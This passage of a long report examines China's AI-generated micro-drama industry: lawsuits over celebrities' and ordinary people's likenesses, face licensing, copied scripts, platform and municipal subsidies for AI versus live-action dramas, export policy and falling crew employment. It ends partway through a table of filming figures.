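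Other resemblances are deliberate. Face-swapping (换脸) puts one person's face onto another person's body in existing footage. Face-blending (融脸) mixes features from several people, so that a viewer recognises the star but software may not. Hongguo admitted in its November notice that blending and altered source photographs were getting past some of its filters.

The simplest way to generate a star's likeness is to ask for the star by name. According to DoNews, The Paper tested four generators by requesting seven celebrities eating pasta, with three rounds for each. ByteDance's Jimeng usually produced a recognisable Chinese star but would not produce the Hollywood ones. Kling, ChatGPT and Gemini had incomplete restrictions. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported that ByteDance had promised safeguards for Seedance 2.0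 in February, after Disney and Paramount sent it legal letters. If the test was representative, ByteDance can block famous faces and has done so more thoroughly for Hollywood stars than for Chinese ones.

Zhao Zhanling, a Beijing lawyer, told Newsgd that producers often call a resemblance pure coincidence. The footage alone does not show whether it was deliberate. To prove that it was, the victim would need the prompts, the reference sheet and the training data, but cannot see any of them.

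### The test of recognisability

Under Chinese law, a victim has to show that people can recognise the face, but not how the producer made it. Article 1018 of the Civil Code defines a likeness as an external image, in any medium, by which others can identify a particular person. Article 1019 forbids making, using or publishing a likeness without consent, and it names forgery by information technology as one kind of infringement. Article 1023 extends the same protection to voices.

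The actress Dilraba Dilmurat won a case at the Hangzhou Internet Court on this basis. The company argued, in effect, that the resemblance was a coincidence. It had asked a language model to write a prompt for a beautiful female reporter, generated a batch of faces, picked one and put it on the actress in the drama. DoNews reports that the court found the outline of the face and its features highly similar to Dilraba's, and also relied on social media posts in which viewers had identified her. The court held the company liable even though its records contained no request for her face.

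By the same reasoning, hiring a lookalike is no defence. The lookalike can consent to the use of their own face, but not on behalf of the star viewers think they see. Some brokers sign up ordinary people who resemble stars and sell their faces to AI producers. One broker told DoNews that these faces cost noticeably more. Ziming considered buying such a face, but the platform's staff advised against it.

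An AI label doesn't remove liability either. On 2 April, the performers' committee of the China Federation of Radio and Television Associations, an industry body, said that content people can link to a particular actor carries liability however it is labelled, including cloned voices and fan remixes. The committee can't fine anyone, but its position on labels follows from the Code, under which liability depends on consent.

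| Plaintiff | Complaint | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilraba Dilmurat | Generated face like hers placed in a drama | Hangzhou Internet Court | Company liable |
| An actress | Two companies swapped her face into a micro-drama | Beijing Internet Court, disclosed March 2026 | Public apology and compensation |
| A voice-over artist | AI imitation of the artist's voice | Beijing Internet Court | Voice rights infringed |
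| A male celebrity | App let users create a virtual companion with his name and photographs | A Beijing court, 2024 | Apology and compensation |
| Qihai (Christine Li) | Villain in *Peach Blossom Hairpin* | Not named in reports | Undecided in late November |
| Zhao Liying | Faces and cover images on Hongguo | Mentougou District People's Court, Beijing | Undecided in late November |

Reports of these rulings rarely give the amount of damages. The voice-over case appears to be one from April 2024, in which the court awarded 250,000 yuan. The artist had recorded audio for a company, which passed the recordings on to a software developer. The court held that owning the recordings did not include a right to build an artificial voice from them. An actor who signed an ordinary filming contract before AI drama existed could make the same argument about footage.

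Li can expect less. Lawyers told AFP that courts award little for an ordinary person's likeness because it has limited commercial value. Her loss may be larger than that value suggests, because she fears that modelling clients will avoid someone associated with a controversy. Her lawyer has also raised her right to reputation, which is separate from her right to her likeness. A lookalike character who beats animals could damage her reputation even if nobody would have paid to use her face.

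### The two lawsuits against Hongguo

Qihai sued the companies that made, distributed and hosted the drama. Baicai settled before the hearing. According to DoNews, Hongguo's operator argued at the hearing that it was a network service provider with a huge amount of material to review. It said that because Qihai was not well known, the platform had no obvious way to recognise her and could not be expected to know about the infringement. Litchi News reported on 25 November that the court had still not ruled.

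The defence relies on how the Civil Code treats platforms. Under Article 1195, a platform that receives a complaint must pass it on to the uploader and take suitable action, such as removing the material. Article 1197 makes the platform jointly liable if it knew or should have known about an infringement and failed to act. To hold Hongguo liable for the period before the first complaint, Qihai has to show that the platform should have known about the infringement.

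Hongguo is probably right that its reviewers could not have recognised her. But the platform could have asked the producer where its leading characters came from, a question it can put to every producer without having to recognise anyone. Hongguo did ask in April, after the complaint, and the producer had no answer.

A 72-hour review after the complaint seems reasonable for a drama of dozens of episodes. It seems less reasonable if the platform let the producer swap the faces and keep earning money in the meantime, but the reports don't establish when Hongguo learned of the replacements.

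In a separate case, Zhao Liying, one of China's best-known actresses, sued Hongguo's operator, its parent company in the Douyin group and a man surnamed Shi. The court held an online hearing on 10 November. According to IT Times, she claims that dramas on the app swapped or blended her features into their characters, and that some used her likeness on the cover to attract viewers. She wants the dramas removed, a published apology and compensation. A lawyer interviewed by The Paper, in a report republished by the Chongqing news site CQNews, thought the case would depend on whether the public can recognise her.

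Hongguo cannot plausibly say that it had never heard of Zhao, so her case tests the other half of its defence, the volume of material. IT Times argued that the platform reviews and releases each drama, so it cannot claim the legal protection for a mere storage service. The article also presents the opposing view, that comparing every frame with every celebrity would cost too much. Hongguo's own notice weakens that objection, because the company says it already stops 99% of suspected cases in advance. Since September, the Measures have also required platforms to review every low-budget title, which weakens the objection further for new dramas but not for those released in the spring.

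Qihai's lawyer told Litchi News that she wants her features removed from the database so that she never again sees traces of herself in a villain. Winning in court would not achieve this, her main goal. Chinese courts generally do not hear claims about infringements that haven't happened yet, so each new drama would need a new lawsuit, taking about a year, and she cannot sue every company that generates images. Fu Jian, a lawyer in Henan, told Xiaoxiang Morning Herald that victims also have little chance of making a platform search and clean its data.

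Deleting Qihai's photographs would not be enough, because a trained model doesn't store them as separate files that an engineer can remove. The company would have to retrain the model or add a filter that recognises and blocks her face. A filter is realistic, since generators already have them for some celebrities, but Qihai would have to give more pictures of herself to the companies she distrusts.

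In late November, Qihai posted that her face had become a "cyber villain" of AI drama and that most villains and ugly characters were about 80% like her. She shared posts from viewers who saw her likeness in *The Ugly Fox*, which Yemengren made alone. Nothing published so far shows that Yemengren used her photographs. One person's pictures are also unlikely to change how a large model draws villains in general. Viewers who followed the scandal may now be quick to see a resemblance, or other studios may have used stills from *Peach Blossom Hairpin* as references. She would have a claim against those studios only in the second case.

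Zhao Zhanling recommends that people in her position record the video immediately, preferably with a blockchain service that proves the date, and then complain to the platform. This is cheaper and faster than a lawsuit. If a platform knows about an infringement and ignores it, the victim can also report it to the internet regulator, which can impose administrative penalties.

### Licensing a face

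An unknown person's face is cheap to license. Ziming told DoNews that most people charge between a few hundred yuan and about a thousand for one drama, with discounts for a package. A lifelike drama of fairly good quality costs 30,000 to 50,000 yuan to make, so five faces at 1,000 yuan each would add 10–17%. Ziming thinks licensing saves money overall. Since the team began buying licences, the generator has flagged fewer faces for accidentally resembling celebrities, and each flag had required extra computing and hours of correction.

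Some teams photograph themselves instead. One producer told ifeng that the team casts colleagues in small parts and makes fun of the boss. This costs nothing, but the team still needs the boss's consent.

On 9 November, the day before the hearing in Zhao Liying's case, Hongguo opened a register where creators can upload a licence or proof of ownership for a virtual character. The platform warned that registration does not guarantee protection against claims. It also offers a free tool that checks pictures before production. By November, creators had run nearly 800,000 items through the tool, which rejected more than 90,000, about one in nine.

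Licensing works differently for stars. In April the streaming service iQiyi announced that 117 performers had joined an "AI artist library" called Nadou Pro, licensing their faces, voices and performance data. DoNews reports that the studios or fan organisations of several actors, including Zhang Ruoyun and Yu Hewei, then denied that the actors had signed any AI licence. iQiyi said that joining only showed willingness to discuss AI projects, and that each project and role needed separate negotiation and consent.

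Under that explanation, the library is something like a casting directory. This is more acceptable than a blanket licence, but readers of the first announcement would not have understood it that way. The denials also show how much actors can lose if people think they have sold their faces, particularly while other actors are suing over the use of theirs without permission.

Several performers have signed narrower deals. The Hong Kong actor Lawrence Ng said in June that he had sold his likeness for an AI film, and that because of his contract he wasn't afraid the buyer would use it in others. In July Joey Wong, who had rarely appeared in public for years, gave the game *Tianxia* an exclusive licence to her likeness from between the ages of 20 and 30. In August the actress Qi Wei launched an official digital double, which has since played a part in an AI drama on Hongguo. Yin Jiaxuan, the micro-drama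 actor Jiang interviewed, would also consider licensing his likeness, though he is at the lower end of the market and would have far less power to set terms.

Zhang Peng, the cultural researcher, told Jiang that the industry needs clearer rules on a licence's scope, its duration and how the parties share revenue. Scope is the hardest to write because someone who licenses their face may not see a scene until it is online, whereas a filmed actor reads the script and can refuse a scene on the day. ifeng describes an AI drama, based on the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, in which the characters closely copied the cast of a famous 1987 television version. In one scene the heroine, Lin Daiyu, slaps her rival, Xue Baochai. Zhang Li, who played Xue in 1987, objected that nobody had her permission and said she would take legal action. A careful contract would name the drama and the role,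 require approval for humiliating or sexual scenes, and state whether the buyer may use the voice, make advertisements or train a model. It may also need to specify an age, as Wong's deal shows.

The length of a licence matters more for a digital double than for filming, because the double doesn't age and can be used in a hundred dramas at once. The licence should therefore state whether existing dramas can stay online after it expires. The person can be paid a fixed fee or a share of revenue. A fee of a few hundred yuan is low if the drama gets 100 million plays, but only about one in two hundred does, so most unknown people would probably earn more from the fee.

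The Civil Code gives people some help in withdrawing permission to use their likeness. Under Article 1022, if a licence does not clearly state how long it lasts, either side can end it at any time with reasonable notice. If it has a fixed term, the person whose likeness it covers can end it for good reason, but may have to compensate the buyer. Article 1021 requires courts to interpret unclear clauses about the use of a likeness in that person's favour. The unannounced replacement of the villains in *Peach Blossom Hairpin* suggests that a finished drama can survive withdrawal, at least for supporting characters.

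A wholly invented character avoids these negotiations but has less value outside the drama, partly because it cannot try the products it advertises, as a licensed actor could. One such character, Fang Taozi, advertised contact lenses and said she had worn them comfortably all day. The authorities ruled this false advertising because she has no eyes, and fined the company behind her 68,000 yuan, according to ifeng.

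### Reworded scripts and pirated remakes

People have rights over their own faces and voices, while copyright protects the work of writers, photographers and film-makers. Both can apply to the same photograph. If the makers of *Peach Blossom Hairpin* did use Li's pictures, the owner of the copyright in them may have a separate claim, even if nobody could recognise the villain as Li.

Replacing the faces in someone else's video can lead to a copyright claim, as it did in Shanghai. CMS's *Anonymised individual v Anonymised applet developer* (2026) describes a photographer who owned the copyright in 13 videos on a video-sharing platform. The developer of a small app used AI to replace the faces in them, without permission and for profit, and the photographer sued in the Jiading district court in 2024. The case concerned what the developer had left unchanged, such as the framing, movement and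 setting. A pirated remake of a micro-drama that gives the actors new faces but keeps the shots copies much the same things.

AI rewording (洗稿) is harder to prove. Copyright protects the way an author tells a story, not the idea behind it, so anyone may write about a woman who is reborn and takes revenge. When a language model has altered every line of dialogue, a writer who complains of copying has to point to more specific similarities, such as the same sequence of scenes, relationships and odd details.

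Micro-dramas make this comparison difficult because honest writers also produce near-identical stories. One viewer told ifeng about more than a dozen AI dramas on Hongguo that shared the same few surnames and a single plot, in which a rich man goes bankrupt and his decorative wife turns out to be a powerful businesswoman. Some of those scripts may be reworded copies, and others may come from writers following the same successful formula. A court would need drafts, dates or prompts to tell them apart.

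One successful complaint was against the AI drama *Jiaozhu Yin* (鲛珠引). According to AI前沿速递, a Sina content account, the drama had more than 23 million plays before it was taken down for using other people's original material, and compensation followed. Another Sina account, 声画观察窗, reported the country's first criminal judgment over copied drama in August. Both accounts compile material from elsewhere, and neither is strong evidence for the details.

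Hongguo tightened its own rules in July. Beijing News reports that creators may not use original characters, costumes, styling or props from someone else's work without permission, or take copyrighted photographs and artwork. The costume rule would have covered the bloggers' complaints about their outfits if the designs were original, but not if they were traditional robes that many people wear, which nobody owns. The rules don't ban reworded scripts, which the regulator singled out in November. Checking pictures before production cannot detect a stolen plot.

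## Who pays for live-action and AI dramas: Hongguo, Kuaishou and Shanghai

The NRTA promised funding for live-action dramas, but platforms control most of the money. A platform can invest in a project, promise the producer a guaranteed payment (保底) or pay a share of revenue after release. City governments add grants, usually after a title has come out. Money promised in advance matters most to live-action producers, who have to pay actors, crews and studios before release.

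### Hongguo's money for live action

In late 2024 Hongguo set up the Guoran Plan (果燃计划) to invest in high-quality titles. The plan covers 30% to 100% of a project's budget and has backed nearly 150 titles, Xinhua Finance reported on 9 November 2026. In *After a flood of AI-generated dramas, China's short-video apps want more real people*, Shen puts the maximum at 2 million yuan per project. With that cap, the plan would have spent at most about 300 million yuan in two years.

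Hongguo opened the plan to AI dramas in the second half of 2026, although Shen describes it as support for live action. Hongguo has since approved nearly 20 AI dramas, or four or five a month. The plan has backed about six titles a month on average since it began, so AI dramas may already make up a large part of its new projects.

Far more producers depended on guaranteed payments. According to ifeng's summary of a LatePost report, Hongguo had paid smaller companies 200,000 to 350,000 yuan for each live-action title. These companies did the filming and received a share of the income after release, while Hongguo kept the script and the copyright. For a title that cost 400,000 yuan to film, the guarantee covered half to seven-eighths of that.

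Hongguo began withdrawing these payments in February 2026. On 3 March, DoNews reported that several contractors had confirmed the cuts and that the biggest projects had kept their guarantees. On 8 March, Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, confirmed that the company was changing the system.

The owner of one production company, whom LatePost calls Zhang Kuan, said nearly all his live-action projects stopped after Hongguo cancelled the guarantee. His company turned to AI comic dramas. A typical live-action title cost a producer like Zhang 400,000 yuan, of which the guarantee had covered 300,000. Losing it raised the amount he risked from 100,000 yuan to the full 400,000, which would pay for about ten AI titles.

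A person familiar with the change told LatePost that Hongguo wanted to stop small contractors from exploiting loopholes to pocket unspent money. A contractor could, for instance, accept 300,000 yuan, film a serial for 200,000 and keep the rest even if nobody watched it. The same person said Hongguo would continue to increase its investment in live action.

The loophole was probably real, but it doesn't explain why Hongguo cancelled the payments altogether when it could have audited contractors' spending or held back part of the money until release. ifeng gives a more convincing commercial reason. Guarantees had attracted producers quickly, and Hongguo no longer needed to offer them once it had enough producers. Cheap AI titles further strengthened its position because the app could fill its catalogue without small film crews.

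Hongguo made its larger promises to live action after the cuts. On 19 March its chief editor, Le Li, said the total content budget for 2026 would rise by about 40% and that AI would not reduce investment in live action. On 15 April Douyin Group announced a special fund of 500 million yuan for live-action dramas. 心月 (2026) reported in *2026中国网络视听大会:抖音集团将投入5亿专项资金,扶持真人短剧内容创新* that the fund would favour original work and realistic subjects. The group also promised extra revenue share for stories with "positive values", clearer accounts of each title's earnings, and a service to match writers, directors and other leading staff with projects.

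The NRTA announced its quality plan at the same conference in Chengdu, according to GMT8 Press' *The State Administration of Radio, Film, and Television has released the Micro-Drama* (2026). Douyin Group's pledge, made nearly seven months before the November speech, therefore fit the regulator's policy well. The 500 million yuan is only about what Hongguo was already paying producers in revenue share each month in spring 2025.

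In May, Xinhua's *Chinese social media giant steps up investment in micro-drama industry* (2026) reported that Douyin Group would put more than 1.5 billion yuan into live action that year, with an average increase of 60% for each title. Shen describes this as the budget for guaranteed payments and adds that top titles could receive up to 1.5 million yuan. Neither source specifies whether the 1.5 billion includes the 500 million announced in April, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

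If the average guarantee was between 200,000 and 350,000 yuan, a 60% increase would raise it to between 320,000 and 560,000. The budget would then pay for roughly 2,700 to 4,700 titles, or 1,000 at the top rate. The NRTA's totals allow for as many as 33,000 titles without AI in the first ten months of 2026. If the true number is close to that, most live-action titles get no guarantee from Hongguo.

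Zhang's account and the company's are therefore compatible. Hongguo can spend more on live action in total while paying fewer producers. A producer of expensive costume serials may be better off than in 2025, but one that used to film a 400,000-yuan romance every month has lost the payment it relied on to do so.

Producers also depend on when the platform pays. In April, DoNews reported that several drama companies blamed late payments from Hongguo for 5.6 million yuan in wages owed to 1,340 people. Hongguo said it had paid what was due. The parties promised to settle the debts by the end of the month.

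### ByteDance's prizes for AI dramas

On 19 October Volcano Engine (火山引擎), ByteDance's cloud-computing arm, launched a prize scheme for AI dramas on Hongguo, which live-action titles cannot enter. According to 财联社, producers must make all of a title's video with Seedance, ByteDance's model, and more than half of it with version 2.5. The prizes depend on how a title ranks in Hongguo's monthly popularity ranking for AI dramas.

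| Monthly rank | Number of titles | Prize per title (yuan) | Total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 21–50 | 30 | 50,000 | 1,500,000 |
| All prizes | 50 | | 4,500,000 |

Only half of the 4.5 million yuan is cash. The rest is vouchers for Volcano Engine's computing services and ByteDance's drama-making software. The vouchers probably cost ByteDance less than their face value, since it supplies the services itself. Companies and individuals can both enter, and the first round closes on 31 January 2027, according to DoNews' *火山引擎推AI漫短剧激励计划，TOP10单部最高20万元* (2026), an automatically generated brief.

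The scheme is small compared with the promises to live action. A year of full prizes would cost 54 million yuan, about a ninth of the April fund. It also does little for an ordinary AI studio. IT Times counted 51,800 new AI dramas on Douyin in September. If a similar number competed each month, the prizes would average 87 yuan a title, and about one title in a thousand would win anything.

The prizes are small compared with the winners' other earnings. Leading AI studios each earn more than 10 million yuan a month in revenue share, according to Huafu Securities, cited by 财联社. That is over twice the entire prize pool. Hongguo's earlier change to its revenue-share multipliers, which favoured lifelike dramas over narrated comics, probably had far more influence on which kinds of drama studios made than these prizes will.

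财联社 argues that ByteDance is paying studios to make a habit of using its products. Winners must spend any vouchers they receive on ByteDance's tools, and their next serial must again use Seedance and appear on Hongguo to qualify. Many studios were already doing this. Long Xinyuan, who runs the production company Chaowei Yingxiang, said in *红果月均使用时长超8300亿分钟，短剧创作者赚钱更难了* (邹 and 谭, 2026) that it used almost nothing but Seedance. Such a company loses nothing by meeting the conditions, while a studio that prefers Kuaishou's Kling has a reason to switch.

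ByteDance can sell the computing needed to make an AI drama and then sell advertising when people watch it, while a film crew buys its cameras, meals and hotel rooms from other companies. ByteDance can therefore want good live-action titles for its app and still earn more from the growth of AI production.

Terms have also worsened for ordinary AI producers. IT Times reported in October that Hongguo had tightened its revenue-share and cooperation rules, begun ranking producers every month and raised its standards for submissions. Only 0.72% of new AI titles on Douyin in September passed 100 million plays. 邹 and 谭 add that the price contractors receive for AI dramas fell from thousands of yuan a minute at the start of the year to hundreds.

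Hongguo can set such terms because producers have few alternatives of the same size. In July and August, viewers spent an average of 832 billion minutes a month on the app, according to QuestMobile data that 邹 and 谭 obtained. That was 3.8 times the combined total for iQiyi, Tencent Video and Youku.

A column in DoNews suggested that Hongguo leaves creators only a tiny share of the profit. A rough calculation gives producers a larger share, about 30% of advertising income, assuming Hongguo still pays out 500 million yuan a month and earns 20 billion a year from advertising. But the payout figure is from 2025, and producers must cover production costs out of their share, so the calculation doesn't show how much profit they keep.

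### Kuaishou's bonuses of 17 November

Kuaishou announced new incentives twelve days after the NRTA official promised live-action dramas support in funding and algorithms. The most generous terms are open only to AI lifelike dramas. ifeng published the rules, which apply until 31 December.

| Incentive | Eligible dramas | Revenue-share multiplier | Extra guaranteed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural stories | AI lifelike only | 1.1 | 10,000 yuan |
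| Mysteries and supernatural folk tales | AI lifelike only | 1.1 | 10,000 yuan |
| Sports stories | AI lifelike only | 1.2 | 20,000 yuan |
| Long viewing time | AI lifelike and live action | 1.15 | None |
| High completion rate | AI lifelike and live action | 1.15 | None |
| New season within two months | Not specified | 1.2 | None |

Every title must run at least 80 minutes. The two 1.15 multipliers apply to older titles that meet the conditions, and a producer can combine multipliers up to a total of 1.5.

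Suppose an AI sports serial and a live-action one each earn 50,000 yuan from organic traffic, the views they get from Kuaishou's feed without paid promotion. The AI serial's producer receives 1.2 times that amount plus 20,000 yuan, or 80,000 yuan in total. The live-action serial's producer receives 50,000 yuan, or 57,500 if the serial later qualifies for one of the viewing bonuses. The AI serial might have cost 40,000 yuan to make and the live-action one 400,000.

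The guaranteed payments are far smaller than the ones Hongguo withdrew from film companies, but AI has lowered production costs enough to make them useful. Kuaishou's payment would cover at most 5% of the live-action serial's production, but it could cover all of an AI title's at the lowest prices contractors now quote.

Kuaishou, one of the largest platforms, also gives eligible AI titles priority review and its top level of support in the feed. The feed support conflicts more directly with the November speech than the cash does, because the official had asked for algorithms to help live action and Kuaishou then reserved extra traffic for dramas that imitate it.

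The speech did not stop Kuaishou, a large platform, from introducing new preferences for AI. Kuaishou broke no rule, because the speech created no binding duty, and it may have planned the scheme weeks earlier. Some of the conditions also fit the official aim of raising quality, since a producer gains from making a serial that people finish.

The scheme fits the December campaign even less well. Kuaishou's list of suitable rural subjects includes the underdog's comeback (逆袭), and ifeng's account recommends the same pattern for sports stories. The NRTA then targeted comebacks among other stock plots, and DoNews reports that platforms' algorithms are not allowed to give such titles priority or extra weight. Kuaishou can still support an unusual story about a village football team, but it can no longer safely give every comeback its best traffic. Kuaishou also invites stories about driving out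 demons in its mystery category, and these risk breaking the ban on promoting superstition.

### The missing figures on live-action sections

In September the NRTA asked platforms to open special sections for live-action dramas, China.com.cn reported. Economic Daily said in a commentary on 27 September that the major platforms were opening them, but it named no platform and gave no traffic figures.

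Neither Xinhua's report on the November speech nor DoNews' text of the December measures mentions the sections, so it is uncertain how many platforms have opened one or whether viewers use them. If the sections had attracted a large audience by November, the NRTA and the platforms would have had good reason to say so.

Live-action titles make up at most 6% of the year's releases, but 36Kr reported that one in five Hongguo users watches live action. If these users watch for about as long as those who watch AI dramas, the average live-action title gets roughly four times the viewing of the average AI one. The available figures therefore don't quite fit Economic Daily's argument that AI dramas have deprived live action of the traffic it needs.

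This estimate is weak because 36Kr doesn't say who measured its figure, and viewers also watch live-action titles from earlier years. If it is roughly right, it explains why investors can move away from live-action dramas even though audiences still like them. A live-action title that draws four times the viewing of an AI title but costs ten times as much earns less than half as much per yuan spent.

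By this reasoning, a live-action section would have to more than double each live-action title's viewing to make the returns equal. A tab that viewers have to look for is unlikely to do that. More space in the main feed might, but the platform would then be showing some viewers titles that its algorithm predicts they will like less.

Douyin's own figures from May, reported by Xinhua, were more encouraging for live-action dramas. Their average daily viewing had nearly quadrupled in a year, and more than 1,100 of them had each passed a billion views. Part of the growth must have come from new users, since Hongguo's daily audience more than doubled in the year to July. The figures also predate the summer, when AI titles took over the top of the rankings.

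WeChat's new free service, Lüpaopao (绿泡泡短剧), has promoted AI as well. One of its trial-period successes, the AI lifelike drama *Yinghou Yaya* (影后芽芽), drew several hundred million plays in three days, according to IT Times. The service could eventually become another buyer of live-action dramas, but WeChat's published figures cover viewing time and retention and don't separate live-action dramas from AI ones.

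### Shanghai's money for AI

Local governments have reasons to finance micro-dramas, since filming brings work for hotels and studios, and AI companies help a city build a technology industry. In May 2026 Shanghai chose a policy built around AI to replace its general micro-drama policy of July 2024. The new measures cite the national "AI Plus" campaign, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy.

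| Area | Main support | Maximum sum in the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A test base and AI agents for drama production | 20% of research costs, up to 10 million yuan |
| Inputs | Computing, models, training data and shared digital assets | Not stated |
| Content | Awards for scripts and finished titles | 50,000 yuan a script; 3 million a title, or 4.5 million if it promotes the city |
| Public services | One-stop centre, faster review and copyright help | Not stated |
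| Companies | Platforms, production brands and one-person AI studios | 2 million yuan a production brand |
| Exports | Base in Pudong and help at foreign festivals | 500,000 yuan a company or project |
| Clusters | AI drama districts in Xuhui, Yangpu and Minhang | Not stated |
| Talent | Training and professional qualifications | 200,000 yuan a course |

Shanghai's measures offer an award of up to 3 million yuan to excellent micro-dramas, "including AI micro-dramas", so live-action dramas can win it too. The script award is open to both kinds. The new service centre will help crews arrange filming, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026). But the measures contain no payment specifically for hiring actors or shooting on location.

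The support for computing and models could be worth more to an ordinary AI studio than the awards, which few titles will win. The drama measures set no amounts for this support, but Shanghai's general AI scheme of July 2025 does. The city set aside 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing, 300 million for the use of AI models and 100 million for training data. A company can recover up to half the cost of using another company's model and up to 30% of the cost of renting computing power. Some small, early-stage companies can recover more of the rent.

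If an AI serial costs 40,000 yuan and half of that goes on generating video, the model voucher could save the studio up to 10,000 yuan. When the studio uses Seedance, the city's money pays part of its bill from ByteDance. Shanghai offers no equivalent discount on film crews' wages.

Some studios may not qualify. The city's 2026 application notice covers companies that develop or apply large models and AI agents, and lists culture and tourism among the priority industries. A studio with its own production software easily fits that description. It is less clear whether officials would accept a two-person team that only enters prompts on another company's website, although the notice includes one-person companies among the fields it supports.

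Shanghai's districts can add to the city's support. Minhang district's draft measures of December 2025 would provide 30 million yuan a year for micro-dramas. They would cover up to 20% of research costs, capped at 2 million yuan, and up to 10% of the cost of building new venues, capped at 3 million yuan. The venue grant could help live action directly because it covers one-stop filming sites as well as digital entertainment spaces.

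Shanghai adopted its measures before Wang called live action the "main force" in September, so the city was not defying him. Its choice shows how two national policies can conflict for local officials. Those responsible for technology can cite "AI Plus", and those responsible for culture the NRTA's preference for human actors.

### Shenzhen's grants for both kinds

Shenzhen offers separate grants for filming in the city and for works made with AI or in ultra-high definition. It also offers grants for prestigious titles and for commercially successful ones. The measures took effect on 13 March 2026 and last three years, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Measures to support microdramas (2026-2029)*. Shenzhen's application guide for 2026 limits each grant to 30% of eligible costs, up to 2 million yuan. A title with a Shenzhen or science-fiction theme can get 50% more, but no title can get more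 than 3 million yuan in total.

An AI drama qualifies if it has appeared on national or provincial television, on the city's own broadcasting platform, or online with at least 100 million plays. The grant may not exceed 30,000 yuan for every ten minutes or 30% of the production cost. An 80-minute serial could receive up to 240,000 yuan under the first limit, but if it cost 80,000 yuan to make, the second limit would reduce the maximum to 24,000 yuan.

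The same percentage is worth more to live action. A company that spends 400,000 yuan filming a serial in Shenzhen could recover up to 120,000. But to get the filming grant, a company must have spent at least 2 million yuan on micro-drama production in the city in 2025 and earned at least 3 million. It must also have completed two titles that passed state review, or ten approved by platforms or released abroad. A newcomer, or a company close to bankruptcy after losing its guarantee from Hongguo, would not qualify.

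A separate tourism grant rewards serials that show Shenzhen. To receive the top grant of 2 million yuan, a live-action serial must include at least 20 different views of the city, totaling at least 40 seconds. It must also appear on a major national television channel or draw 100 million plays online.

Producers of AI dramas can also receive up to 5,000 yuan a minute, on top of the ordinary grant, for recognisable generated scenes of Shenzhen's landmarks. The maximum is ten times what the cheapest teams spend to make a minute of AI video. The guide doesn't make clear whether the general limit of 30% applies to this bonus. If it does, the bonus will add little for cheap titles. Otherwise, a studio could profit by setting long conversations in front of a generated skyline.

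At least half of the titles funded by Shenzhen's grants for AI and ultra-high definition should use AI. The city keeps other money for physical filming. This split is closer to the "two wheels" approach of Henan's regulator than to Shanghai's emphasis on AI.

Shenzhen pays all its grants only after a serial has been released and auditors have checked its costs. The audits prevent the kind of profit that Hongguo complained about, but late payment is a drawback for small live-action companies, which need enough cash to finish the serial first. A bank might lend against an expected grant, though places are limited and the producer cannot be sure of getting a grant.

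### Why export policy favours AI

The NRTA's preference for live action is weakest in its export policy, and Wang has called AI a "new engine" for exports. AI appeals mainly because a producer can change a finished drama for another country without calling back the cast.

At first, exporters translated the subtitles, swapped faces and matched lip movements to the new language. 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal, reports that they now also change the characters' appearance and the cultural setting. Hao Cheng, who works on AI at the streaming service Mango TV, told the newspaper that AI can adapt Chinese internet jokes, costumes and scenery for Western viewers. Previously, a company needed a separate local team for this.

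A live-action serial is harder to adapt in this way. Even if an exporter replaces the actors' faces, their performances remain in the footage, and their contracts may not allow this. A studio with AI-made characters can change their faces without anyone's permission, as long as the new faces don't resemble real people.

Advertising spending suggests that exporters expect the method to work. 中国证券报 cites TikTok data showing that spending to promote dramas in North America was 954% higher in May than at the start of the year. Growth was 887% in Europe, 768% in South-East Asia, 612% in Japan and South Korea, and 557% in Latin America. The newspaper takes this as evidence that foreign audiences increasingly accept AI dramas. But advertising spending can rise this much from a low base before viewers have spent anything.

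Draft rules from the NRTA offer more traditional help for exports. Jiemian's *China proposes measures to support global expansion of short-form dramas* reports that they would make it easier for foreign writers, directors and performers to join Chinese productions, and would support simultaneous release at home and abroad. Live-action producers could benefit from both, particularly from being able to hire actors from the countries they export to.

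City grants for exports don't require AI either. Shenzhen reserves about half the places in its commercial category for titles that have been released abroad and earned at least 500,000 yuan there. The grant is limited to 10% of those earnings or 30% of costs, whichever is lower, and an overseas title can receive an extra 20% of that amount. A live-action serial that cost 400,000 yuan and earned 1 million abroad could receive up to 120,000 yuan. An AI version that cost 40,000 yuan and earned the same amount could receive only 14,400, but its profit before the grant would be 960,000 yuan, compared with 600,000 for the live-action serial.

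## Actors and crews as filming declines

Micro-dramas employed many people before AI took over most of the production. In a Peking University study, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 690,000 people worked directly on micro-dramas in 2025. About 450,000 of them belonged to production teams, which include writers and editors as well as camera, lighting, costume and make-up workers. Another 207,000 were extras, and only 32,000 were main actors. The industry also supported an estimated 1.34 million indirect jobs in businesses that serve it, such as hotels, restaurants and equipment rental.

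No official body counts these jobs. The researchers visited filming centres, interviewed people there, compared several sources and built a model from the results. They estimated the 1.34 million indirect jobs by multiplying the direct total of 690,000 by 1.95, the bottom of a range from earlier research on cultural industries. Any error in the direct total therefore carries over to the indirect one.

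The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, estimated 219,000 direct and 428,000 indirect jobs for 2024, according to *China’s Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma Jichao, 2026). Its indirect figure is also 1.95 times its direct one. If both estimates were right, direct employment would have tripled in a year when the market only doubled, so the two teams probably counted jobs differently.

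The Peking University study also puts direct labour at 36.85 million working days, or about 53 days per job. A full-time employee works about 250 days a year, so at most about one in five of the 690,000 could have worked full-time on micro-dramas. The researchers preferred days to headcounts because people move constantly between crews and a headcount can include the same person twice.

Li Jun, a director in Zhengzhou, said crews routinely worked 14 to 16 hours a day, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*. She carried quick-acting heart medication on set and remembered ambulances coming three times in one afternoon. At 15 hours a day, 53 days on set equal about 100 eight-hour days.

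### Empty sets in Hengdian, Zhengzhou and Xi'an

Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang province, has China's largest film studios and made most of the country's costume micro-dramas. Nearly 60 micro-drama crews were filming there each week in October 2025 and about 20 in October 2026, according to the studios' own data, which Caixin published in late November. This is the best count available because it compares the same month in both years.

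| What was counted | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews filming each week, Hengdian | Nearly 60 (October 2025) | About 20 (October 2026) | Caixin |
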